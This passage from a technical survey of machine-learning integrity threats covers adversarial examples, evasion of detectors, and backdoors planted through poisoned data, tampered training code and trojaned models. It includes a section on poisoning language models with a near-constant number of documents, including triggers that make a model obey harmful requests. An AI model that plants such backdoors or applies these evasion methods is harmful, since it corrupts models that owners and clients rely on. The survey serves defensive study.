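Overwriting the answer is easier for an operator than altering the input, but altering the input makes sense when the later steps are protected. If the model runs inside a TEE, or the operator has to prove that the agreed model produced the answer, a forged posterior vector will fail the check, but an altered picture will pass unless the check also ties the model's input to the frame that the robot sent.

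Researchers keep adversarial perturbations small, within a budget such as 8/255, so that a person who sees the picture won't notice them. Nobody normally looks at the array in a server's memory, so the operator can exceed that budget or swap in an entirely different picture. The operator has a reason to keep the change small only if somebody may later look at the stored frame, or if an automatic check compares it with the original and tolerates small differences.

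### Training models to resist

The main defence against small changes is adversarial training, in which the model owner attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the change δ, within the budget, that raises the loss most for a training picture x. The outer part adjusts the parameters to make the average of that worst loss as small as possible, where E denotes the average. In practice, for each batch of pictures, the training program alters the pictures with a few steps of projected gradient descent against the current model, then adjusts the parameters using the altered pictures and their true labels. This training is slow because the model keeps changing, so the attacks have to be computed afresh for each batch.

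Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a model against the single-step attack, which cut its error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training against a single-step attack can leave a model open to attacks with more steps, and Mądry and colleagues set out to fix this weakness. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary pictures, which is a problem for edge computing, where processors are often small.

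Researchers report such models' clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures they classify correctly, and their robust accuracy, the share they still classify correctly when an attacker may alter each picture within the budget. Nobody can try every possible change, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack can lower it. Most recent work measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, including two variants of projected gradient descent and one black-box method.

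In late 2020, RobustBench's public leaderboard of defended models, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Within that limit, AutoAttack had found a change that made the network misclassify essentially every test picture. The network from Mądry and colleagues had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy, and the best entry had 91.10% and 65.87%.

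In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the leaderboard's figures again in July 2026. The table lists the model with the highest robust accuracy for each of three image datasets. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and ImageNet has a thousand classes and larger photographs.

| Pictures | Budget per value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
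| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

An attacker can therefore still turn about one in five of the leader's correct answers into wrong ones on CIFAR-10, and two in five on CIFAR-100.

It is not certain which model leads on CIFAR-10, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks a different model of the same architecture first. This may be because Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone, while RobustBench also accepts evaluations with attacks designed for a particular defence. If so, the true figure for the model in the table is below 75.28%. The newest model that Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures are the best in July 2026 but not new. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

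Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, and on ImageNet the average gap was 8.5 points. For a robot that is attacked at most once a year, several extra mistakes in every hundred ordinary frames may well do more harm than the attacks would. An owner whose model reads passes at a guarded gate could reasonably choose the robust model.

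All these figures hold only for the stated budget and kind of change. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, describes a 2023 benchmark of 16 models and nine kinds of attack. The models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could use whichever kind worked best on each model. Talluri's own tests on leading CIFAR-10 models found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness over several kinds of change. These are one author's results, but like the earlier benchmark, they indicate that a model trained against small changes to pixel values may resist little else.

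Talluri also discusses a popular alternative called diffusion-based purification, which adds noise to each incoming picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's change too. The method seemed robust until researchers reported in 2025 that its robustness collapsed when they corrected two mistakes in earlier tests, which had computed the gradients through the purifier incorrectly and sampled too little of its randomness.

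Adversarial training may help against a vandal or a network attacker who has to keep the change small. It gives almost no protection against the server's operator, who can ignore that limit, and it lowers the model's accuracy on unaltered queries.

### Detecting altered inputs

Because robust classification is hard, many researchers have tried to detect adversarial examples instead. When a detector flags a suspicious picture, the client can slow down, take another frame or ask a person.

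Some detectors use a second neural network trained to tell altered pictures from natural ones. Others compute statistics of the picture or of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it produces before its answer, and raise an alarm when these statistics fall outside their usual range. A third kind blurs the picture or adds randomness to the model and checks whether the answer changes, because answers to adversarial examples are thought to change more easily than answers to natural pictures.

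In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of these kinds and defeated all of them. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was there. Against an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked, five gave no extra protection, three required only a slightly larger change to the input, and the last two helped only on simple pictures.

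One of the ten detectors was a separate network trained to tell natural pictures from adversarial ones. On handwritten digits, it was right 98% of the time when the attacker didn't try to evade it. To defeat it, Carlini and Wagner combined the ten-class classifier and the detector into a single classifier with an eleventh class, which wins whenever the detector flags a picture as adversarial. They then ran their usual targeted attack on this combined classifier, aiming for one of the original ten classes, so any picture that reached its target fooled both the classifier and the detector. The attack succeeded every time, and the average distance from the original picture rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

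On CIFAR-10, the same detector performed poorly even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it. To catch 70% of the altered pictures, it had to flag 40% of the natural ones. At ten frames a second, the robot would discard about four good frames every second.

Since then, researchers have treated a detector's success against attackers who don't know about it as weak evidence. An edge operator can inspect any detector installed on its server unless a TEE hides it.

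In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) gave a mathematical reason to doubt strong claims about detection. He proved that a detector robust up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2. A detector is robust in this sense if it labels the clean picture correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects the picture.

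Suppose the attacker has moved the clean picture x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. The classifier runs the detector on x̂ and returns the picture's label if the detector accepts it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The picture it finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, and so at most ε from x. Within that distance the detector never accepts a picture with a wrong label, so the label must be right. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

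The construction doesn't give a practical classifier, because finding an accepted picture among all those nearby is intractable for a neural network. The theorem also doesn't show that good detectors are impossible, since a fast and robust detector could exist even if the classifier built from it would take far too long to run.

Tramèr's case against strong detection claims therefore also rests on an empirical premise. The evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does, and nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by using slower algorithms. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did. A claim of very robust detection thus implies a very robust, though slow, classifier, and deserves as much scepticism as a claim to have built one. For example, a detector that handles 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly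 at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known figure without extra data was about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. Later tests broke many of those 12. The premise may be wrong, but it seems a reasonable basis for asking more of a detector's designers.

The theorem also works in reverse. One can turn a classifier robust up to ε/2 into a slow detector robust up to ε by rejecting any picture that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. If the CIFAR-10 leader's robust accuracy at 8/255 really is 75.28%, the resulting detector handles at least that share of pictures at 16/255. But it may reject or mislabel nearly a quarter of ordinary pictures, while the classifier alone mislabels 6.4%.

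Tramèr's result applies to a detector that has only the altered picture, as the client does when someone has changed the scene. When a network attacker or the server made the change, the robot still has the original, and comparing the two copies reveals any alteration, however small. The two sides can compare cryptographic hashes instead of the pictures themselves. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single pixel does. It is still hard to learn which array of numbers the model received, because a dishonest server can return the hash of the clean frame and run the model on another. A detector on the robot doesn't help, because it would examine the robot's own clean frame and find nothing wrong.

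A detector on the server examines the right picture, provided the server runs it and reports the result honestly. *VERA* (Chatterjee, Talapatra and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) addresses part of this problem with hardware performance counters, which are processor registers that count low-level events such as instructions executed. An adversarial example can produce unusual activations in the model, which can change how the processor behaves, and the counters may register the difference. The detector therefore needs no access to the model's internals.

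In VERA, the edge device must prove to a remote model owner that its counter readings fall within a range measured in advance on benign inputs, but it doesn't send the readings because they could leak private information. The device first commits to a reading by sending a cryptographic value that fixes the number without revealing it. It then sends a zero-knowledge range proof, which shows that the committed number lies within the range and discloses nothing else about it. Proofs about a single number require much less work than general-purpose proofs of a whole computation. In tests with several attacks on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, verification added only milliseconds, and the device could spread the work of producing proofs over a batch of inferences.

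A range proof alone shows that the committed number is in range, but not that it came from the counter or that the counter was measuring the inference in question. An operator who controls the software could commit to an invented reading, unless a TEE or some other trusted part of the hardware takes the measurement. VERA therefore protects an honest device against hostile pictures better than it protects against a hostile operator. It may also share an old weakness of detectors, since an attacker who knows which events the device counts could search for changes that fool the model while keeping the counts in the benign range. The counters supply no gradient, which makes this search harder, but black-box attacks don't need one. Swapping the picture for an ordinary photograph of a speed-limit sign would presumably raise no alarm, because the photograph contains no adversarial changes for the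 counters to detect.

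## Backdoors planted through poisoned training data

An attacker has to compute a new adversarial example for each picture. With a backdoor, the attacker does the hard work once, while the model owner is still training the model. Afterwards, a trigger such as the small yellow square on the robot's stop sign is enough to produce the wrong answer. Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, by inserting or altering some of the examples that the owner trains on.

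### How poisoning works

Suppose an attacker wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to label a picture "bird" whenever a small black-and-white pattern appears in the corner. The pattern is the trigger, and "bird" is the target label. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, 5,000 in each class, and the attacker can tamper with 500 of them (1%). The attacker picks 500 at random, pastes the pattern into each and sets every label to "bird". About 50 already showed birds, so about 450 now have a wrong label. The owner then trains the classifier on the dataset as usual.

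The training program treats all the examples alike, so it minimises a sum of two losses:

min over θ of [ Σ L(θ, x, y) + Σ L(θ, T(x), t) ]

The first sum is the clean loss over the 49,500 untouched pictures x and their true labels y. The second is the triggered loss over the 500 doctored pictures, where the function T adds the trigger and t is the target label. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes the backdoor as a secondary task that the model learns alongside its primary one.

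Five hundred pictures can affect a model because it learns most from the examples it gets wrong. With the usual loss, each picture contributes −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the picture's label. Suppose the model already gives the clean pictures' labels a probability of 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05 each, or 2,540 in all. If it ignores the pattern, it may give "bird" a probability of only 0.001 on a doctored picture of a truck, for a loss of 6.9. The 450 mislabelled pictures then add about 3,110, so less than 1% of the dataset accounts for more than half of the total loss.

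Training can lower the triggered loss without raising the clean loss much, because the two sums are over different inputs. They would conflict only if many ordinary pictures contained the trigger and had other labels. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) explains the idea with two imaginary networks, one that classifies the picture and one that only looks for the trigger. A final layer passes on the classifier's answer unless the second network detects the trigger. The attacker can't add a network to the owner's design, but training can find parameters that make a single network do both jobs. In a backdoored traffic-sign model, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

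The trigger is also easy to learn because it looks much the same every time, while birds vary. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), models generally learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, although some clean examples reach a similarly low loss.

Researchers judge the result by the model's clean accuracy and by the attack success rate, which Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define as

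Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

where f(T(x)) is the class that the model predicts for a new picture with the trigger added. The condition y ≠ t leaves out pictures that already belong to the target class, because a clean model would call most of those "bird" anyway. A high rate on new pictures shows that the network has learned the pattern instead of memorising the 500 doctored pictures.

### BadNets and the stop sign

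The robot's misread stop sign has a precedent in *BadNets*, a 2017 paper in which Gu and colleagues poisoned a dataset of 8,612 pictures of American stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They pasted a trigger about the size of a Post-it note onto pictures of stop signs, relabelled these as speed-limit signs and trained a detector on the altered dataset. They did this separately for each of three triggers.

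| Trigger in training | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

An owner who checked only the average would probably have accepted all three models. But accuracy on speed-limit signs dropped, by as much as 12 points with the bomb, so checking each class might have made the owner suspicious.

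A sticker could also cause mistakes by covering part of a sign, but this effect appears to be small. Gu and colleagues tested a related attack that assigned a random wrong label to any sign with a yellow square. The square lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored network's accuracy on such signs was 1.3%. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This result comes from one photograph, so it shows that the attack can work outdoors but not how reliably.

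*BadNets* assumes a powerful attacker, a dishonest company that the model's owner pays to train it, which therefore controls the training settings as well as the data. In some tests on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues had to change these settings before training worked. They also used a lot of poisoned data, and reported as a notable result that the digit attack succeeds when doctored pictures make up only 10% of the training set. Two years later, Turner and colleagues repeated the basic attack on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 doctored pictures, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough.

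### Fainter triggers and a weaker attacker

Later in 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that an attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training. Their attacker can slip a few examples into the training data, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might, but doesn't know the model's design and hasn't seen the rest of the data.

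They also made the trigger hard to see by blending it into the whole picture:

T(x) = α · k + (1 − α) · x

Here k is a pattern the same size as the picture, and α sets how strongly it shows. With α at 0.2, a mid-grey pixel of 0.50 becomes 0.60 where the pattern is white. The attacker can use a faint blend in the training data, which somebody may inspect, and a stronger one when attacking the trained model.

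Chen and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model with about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. They blended a pattern of random noise into 115 pictures at strength α = 0.2 and labelled them all as one chosen person. When they presented faces blended at the same strength, the model recognised 54% of them as that person. At α = 0.5, it recognised 97%. They counted a success only if the model gave the target a probability above 0.85, so a client who rejects uncertain answers would have accepted these wrong ones. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean pictures was 97.82%, against 97.83% for an unpoisoned model.

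The 115 pictures are only about 0.02% of the dataset, but they all have the same person's label. The dataset averages about 470 pictures per person, so roughly a fifth of the pictures under that name would show somebody else. Anyone who looked through them would notice the wrong faces, however faint the pattern.

An attacker standing in front of a camera can't use a blended pattern, so Chen and colleagues also tested glasses as a trigger. They photographed five people wearing real sunglasses and reading glasses, at five angles each, and tested each person on a model trained without any photographs of that person. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 100% for two of the five people, but the rate for the others stayed below 100% even with 200 examples. Reading glasses worked less well. A physical trigger can work on people who are absent from the training data, but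 its reliability depends on the object, the wearer and the angle.

### Poison with correct labels

Wrong labels make both attacks easier to detect. To show this, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures, then used it to rank 50,000 training pictures, 100 of them poisoned, by loss, which should be high for wrong labels. The top 300 included about 20 poisoned pictures, where a random 300 would usually include one or none. A person who looked through those 300 would see a trigger on several obviously mislabelled pictures.

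Attackers can avoid this by poisoning only pictures that belong to the target class, so that every label is correct. For the robot, they would doctor pictures of speed-limit signs and later put the trigger on a stop sign. When Turner and colleagues simply added the trigger to correctly labelled pictures, the attack mostly failed. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. The network could recognise the pictures from their content, so learning the trigger would have done little to reduce its training errors.

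They solved this by making the picture's content harder for a network to use. Before adding the trigger, they altered each chosen picture with projected gradient descent to raise the loss of a separate model, which they had trained themselves, on the picture's true class. A person still sees a bird, but a network has difficulty recognising it and relies on the trigger to predict the label. They limited the total change to a distance of 300 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 5 levels per value if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture. The attacker uses these adversarial perturbations to plant the backdoor, and the client's later query needs only the trigger to activate it.

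With 75 such pictures, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the target classes. A fainter trigger needed about 300, or 0.6% of the dataset. A common training step that randomly flips and crops pictures made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Turner and colleagues solved this by repeating the pattern in all four corners.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels on poisoned examples, generally need a higher poisoning rate and succeed less often than attacks that change labels. *Narcissus* (2022) is a partial exception. Earlier clean-label attacks relied on knowledge of the whole training set, but *Narcissus* needs only representative examples of the target class and poisons 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 pictures in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer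 Vision Domain* (2025) still lists clean-label poisoning among the most troublesome threats, because checks for wrong labels don't find it.

### Poisoning from inside the training code

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the dataset, by altering a shared software library used in training. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. A model owner who takes every picture with secure cameras and labels it in-house can still be attacked this way.

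The altered code is in the part of the library that computes the loss. For each batch of pictures, it first computes the ordinary loss. It then makes copies of the pictures in memory, adds the trigger, gives them the target label and computes a second loss. Finally, it returns a weighted sum to the training program:

loss = α₀ · L(θ, x, y) + α₁ · L(θ, T(x), t)

This is the same objective as before, except that the code sets the balance between the two losses, which in ordinary poisoning depends on the number of doctored pictures. (The α here is a weight, unrelated to the strength of a blended pattern.) The attacker can't tune the weights by trial and error without seeing the model, so the code computes them during training. If g₀ and g₁ are the gradients of the two losses, it looks for non-negative weights that add up to 1 and minimise

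‖α₀g₀ + α₁g₁‖²

When the gradients are at right angles and g₁ is twice as long as g₀, g₀ gets a weight of 0.8 and g₁ gets 0.2, which keeps the task with the steeper loss from dominating the other. Unless the combined gradient is zero, a small enough step against it lowers both losses.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on ImageNet, with "hen" as the target label. A network trained from scratch had 65.3% clean accuracy with or without the backdoor, and the backdoored version classified 99% of pictures with a nine-pixel trigger as hens. They also took a network that someone else had trained on clean data and, with only five more passes through the data, planted a backdoor triggered by a single pixel. This backdoor also had a 99% success rate, and it lowered clean accuracy from 69.1% to 68.9%.

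A backdoor can also produce wrong answers that vary with the input. The researchers trained a model to read two-digit numbers, but to return the sum of the digits if the picture contained one pattern and their product if it contained another. Given a picture of 73, it returned 73 with no trigger, 10 with the first trigger and 21 with the second. Its accuracy was about 96% on ordinary pictures and 95% on each of the two hidden tasks.

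Inspecting the training set won't reveal the attack, because the poisoned pictures exist only in memory. However, a careful reviewer can find the malicious instructions in the source code. The attack also takes extra time and memory, though the code can reduce this overhead by running only near the end of training or on a fraction of the batches. In 2020, the automated tests of three popular libraries checked the shape of the loss but not whether its value was correct, so they would have missed the attack.

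### How many poisoned examples are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents in a language model's training data mattered much more than their share of it. Most work on poisoning has described the poison as a share. That makes large models look safer, because their owners train them on more data, and an attacker would have to plant an impractically large number of documents to reach the same share.

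They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. To measure this, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

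The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the data, which would have been 260 million tokens.

The objective suggests that this happens because additional clean text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, so it does little to teach the model a different response to it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. In smaller experiments, they found the same pattern for a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

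Anthropic, which took part in the study, restricts the claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Work in 2026 filled some of these gaps. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found in 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of poisoned examples, not their share, again determined whether a more complex backdoor took hold, and that no backdoor did with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters survived a full sequence of later training on clean data. That study set the poison as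 a share of the data and trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so it doesn't test whether a constant number of poisoned examples is enough. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model and describes scaling that depends on the regime. A rule measured in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters may therefore not hold for much larger ones.

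None of these studies covers image classifiers. Turner and colleagues needed 75 poisoned images and Chen and colleagues used 115, which are similar numbers for datasets that differed twelvefold in size. This is weak evidence that a constant number is also enough for images, because the triggers, models and target labels differed too. It is safer for a model owner to assume that even a tiny share of poisoned data can plant a backdoor.

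### Who acts, and when

The attacker may have acted years before the robot reaches the crossing, by posting doctored pictures online, mislabelling a batch of pictures as a contractor or changing a few lines in a shared library. The model owner then trained the model with the tampered data or code, found the expected accuracy on clean test pictures and delivered the model to every edge server that needed it. The attacker didn't need access to any edge server, or even to know which ones would run the model.

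An investigation that starts at the server will therefore find an honest operator and the agreed parameters. The evidence is with the model owner, if the owner kept it. For ordinary poisoning, that means the training data. After a blind attack the data are clean, and the investigator needs the exact version of the training code instead. (An attacker can also build a backdoor into a finished model, which leaves no trace in either.)

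The backdoor does nothing until a trigger appears, and whether the server is at fault depends on who supplies the trigger. If a vandal sticks a yellow square on the sign, the square is already in the robot's frame x, so a server that runs the agreed model correctly on x still returns the wrong answer.

A malicious operator who knows about the backdoor can instead paste the square onto a clean frame. The server then returns M∗(T(x)), which breaches service integrity because M∗(x) would have been "stop". As with adversarial examples, this attack is mainly useful when a TEE or a proof protects the model's run. Unlike them, it needs no gradients and almost no computation. Someone who later looks at the server's stored frame may also mistake the square for a real sticker.

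The operator can use a much subtler trigger than a vandal who marks a street sign. Altering a single pixel in the array of numbers that the model receives is enough, whereas a mark that small on a sign would hardly be visible to the camera.

Some backdoors respond to a feature that occurs naturally in inputs, so nobody has to add a trigger deliberately. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to rate film reviews as positive or negative, with a backdoor for any review that mentions the director Ed Wood. It rated 98% of such reviews as positive, compared with 53% for a clean model. In images, the trigger could be a rare car colour. The feature has to be rare, because frequent errors would lower clean accuracy and the owner might notice. The attacker can't control when the wrong answers occur, but doesn't have to be near the client or the server when they do.

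## Backdoors in pre-trained models and in the server's copy

A model owner who uses clean data and clean training code can still end up serving a backdoored model, because an attacker can also add a backdoor to a finished model. Many owners start with a pre-trained model, which somebody else has trained on a large general dataset and published, and adapt it to their own task. If the published model has a backdoor, the owner's model may inherit it. An attacker who controls the edge server can also alter a sound model after it is delivered. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020), a review that sorts backdoors by the access the attacker needs, lists "pretrained" and "post-deployment" attacks separately.

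If a pre-trained model already contains a backdoor when its owner downloads it, the backdoor is part of the model that the server agrees to run, so only a change made on the server breaches service integrity. The owner can in principle detect such a change by comparing the server's copy with a clean one, but may have no clean copy to compare with if the backdoor was in the download.

### Trojaning a published model

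Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, considered an attacker who downloads a public model, changes it and republishes it. The attacker has all the parameters but none of the training data, which developers often keep private, so ordinary poisoning is difficult. The researchers first tried further training a face-recognition network on faces from another dataset, all stamped with a trigger. The network then identified 99% of stamped faces from the new dataset as the target person, but only 36% of stamped faces from its original dataset. The extra training had changed the parameters too little to outweigh what the network had already learned about the people in the original dataset.

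The attack that worked has three steps. The attacker first computes a trigger to suit the model. To do this, the attacker chooses an area of the picture, such as the outline of a logo, and a neuron (a unit that outputs a single number) in one of the middle layers. Gradient descent then adjusts the pixels in that area until the neuron's output is as high as possible. The choice of neuron matters. In one test, the finished attack succeeded on 91.6% of stamped faces from the original dataset with a well-chosen neuron, whose output rose from 0 to 107, but on 47.4% with a randomly chosen neuron, whose output stayed at 0.

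Next, the attacker builds a substitute for the missing training data. For each person the network can recognise, the attacker starts with an average of unrelated faces and adjusts the pixels until the network classifies the image as that person with very high confidence. The result rarely looks like the person to a human, but it contains the features the network uses to recognise them.

Finally, the attacker retrains the model on two copies of each reconstructed picture, one without the trigger under its own label and one with the trigger under the target's label. The copies with the trigger strengthen the connection between the chosen neuron and the target's output, while the clean copies keep the rest of the network's behaviour roughly the same. The attacker retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron to save time.

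A backdoor with a semi-transparent trigger covering 7% of the picture lowered the face network's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2.6 percentage points. With the trigger added, the network identified 95.5% of faces from its original dataset and all faces from another dataset as the target. A speech-recognition network lost 3 points of accuracy and an age-estimation network lost 0.2, and the trigger worked every time on both. Liu and colleagues write that their attack takes less than a day even for a very complex model, but their timings for the face network add up to more than three and a half days on a laptop. That is still short compared with the weeks or months they say it takes to train such a model.

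The model owner can detect this attack by comparing the download's hash with a trustworthy hash of the original, such as one published by its developer. A hash from the attacker's download page is useless because it will match the altered file. If the attacker trained the model from the start, no clean original exists and every comparison will succeed. The owner, the operator and the client can then all confirm that the server holds the agreed file, even though that file contains the backdoor.

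### Fine-tuning and distillation

Owners usually fine-tune a downloaded model on their own pictures. This changes the model's parameters but does little to remove a backdoor, because those pictures hardly ever contain the trigger. Many owners instead keep the downloaded layers fixed as a feature extractor, which turns each picture into a list of numbers, and train only new final layers that turn those numbers into classes. A backdoor in the extractor then stays unchanged, though the new layers may not respond to it as the attacker hoped.

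In *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019), when the model's owner trained only new final layers on a backdoored extractor, the model had 91.56% accuracy on ordinary inputs, against 91.70% with a clean extractor, and the trigger worked 38.15% of the time. When the owner also fine-tuned the extractor's layers, accuracy rose to 95.24% and the trigger still worked 18.20% of the time.

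The more thorough fine-tuning halved the attack's success rate and produced a better model, so an owner with enough pictures has good reason to do it. But the trigger still worked nearly one time in five, which is useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. These results also cover only one attack, and image backdoors may well vary as widely in how they withstand further training as the language-model backdoors described earlier.

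Distillation trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to copy the posterior vectors that the old model gives for a set of pictures. Owners use it to fit a model onto a weak edge processor. The new model doesn't inherit the old parameters, and if none of the pictures contains the trigger, none of the answers it copies is backdoored. Distillation should therefore remove most backdoors, though this is inferred from how it works, not measured. It would fail if the attacker had also added doctored pictures to the owner's set, or had chosen a trigger that occurs in ordinary pictures.

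Fine-tuning or distilling a model also produces a new file, whose hash matches none that the original developer published. A client who is told only the new hash can't use it to find out which download the model came from.

### Altering the server's copy

An operator can add a backdoor to a delivered model by retraining it on poisoned data, much as an attacker would during the original training. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on a network that classifies German traffic signs, using doctored images equal in number to 20% of the original training set. The retrained network gave the attacker's label to 97.4% of signs with the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by only 0.3 points from 97.0%. Retraining took about a tenth of the original training time. It worked badly for adding several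 backdoors at once, and the success rate fell to 52.3% with eight target classes.

The TrojanNet attack leaves the delivered model's weights unchanged. (Weights multiply a layer's inputs and make up nearly all of a network's parameters.) Instead, the attacker adds a tiny second network beside the original. It has four layers of eight neurons each and about 0.01% as many parameters as VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. TrojanNet thus implements the two-network arrangement that *BadNets* described only hypothetically.

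The small network reads a single patch of 4 by 4 pixels. Each trigger is a pattern with five black pixels and eleven white ones, and since there are 4,368 ways to arrange these, the attacker can give every class a trigger of its own. The attacker trains the small network separately to recognise the patterns and to output zeros for anything else. A final layer then merges the two outputs:

y = softmax( α · yₜ / τ + (1 − α) · yₒ / τ )

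Here yₜ is the small network's output, yₒ is the original model's posterior vector, and Tang and colleagues set α to 0.7 and τ to 0.1. The softmax function turns a list of numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by their total. On an ordinary picture yₜ is all zeros, so the original model's top class doesn't change. When the trigger is present, the attacker's class has a weight of 0.7 against at most 0.3 for any other, so it becomes the top class.

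TrojanNet's triggers worked every time on traffic signs, two face datasets and ImageNet, where each of the thousand classes had its own trigger. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by no more than 0.1 points, and adding the module took seconds. Two detection methods that flagged the models backdoored by retraining missed TrojanNet.

Those accuracy figures measure only whether the labels are correct, but the merging formula as printed also changes the posterior vector substantially. Suppose the original model gives a stop sign a probability of 0.90 among the 43 German sign classes. After merging, the same frame scores about 0.26, and no ordinary frame can score above 0.33. A frame with a trigger scores about 0.95. A robot that ignores answers below 0.5 would reject every answer for an ordinary frame and accept the false answers for triggered ones. Its owner would soon notice, though a client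 who receives only labels would not. An attacker could probably fix this by returning the original vector unchanged whenever the trigger is absent.

The trigger must also be placed exactly on the patch that the small network reads, which is much easier for an operator than for someone attaching a sticker.

The model owner has a hash of the file as delivered, which is a reliable reference for checking the server's copy. Retraining changes the weights and TrojanNet adds a module, so either attack changes the hash of the whole file. A hash of the original weights alone would miss TrojanNet, because it leaves those weights unchanged.

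He, Zhang and Lee (2018) point out in *VerIDeep* that a dishonest host, asked to hash the model on its server, can simply report the value that the customer expects. Asking for the file back doesn't help, because the host can keep a clean copy for inspections and serve the altered one. The paper also considers attackers who alter the model on its way to the server or break into the storage. An honest operator can catch both by hashing the file on arrival and at intervals afterwards, unless the intruder also controls the program that computes the hash. Against a dishonest operator, the owner needs a measurement that the operator can't falsify, such as one made inside a TEE, or test queries whose answers change when the parameters do. Most clients have neither the file nor its correct hash, and depend on the owner to check.

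### Backdoors in the architecture

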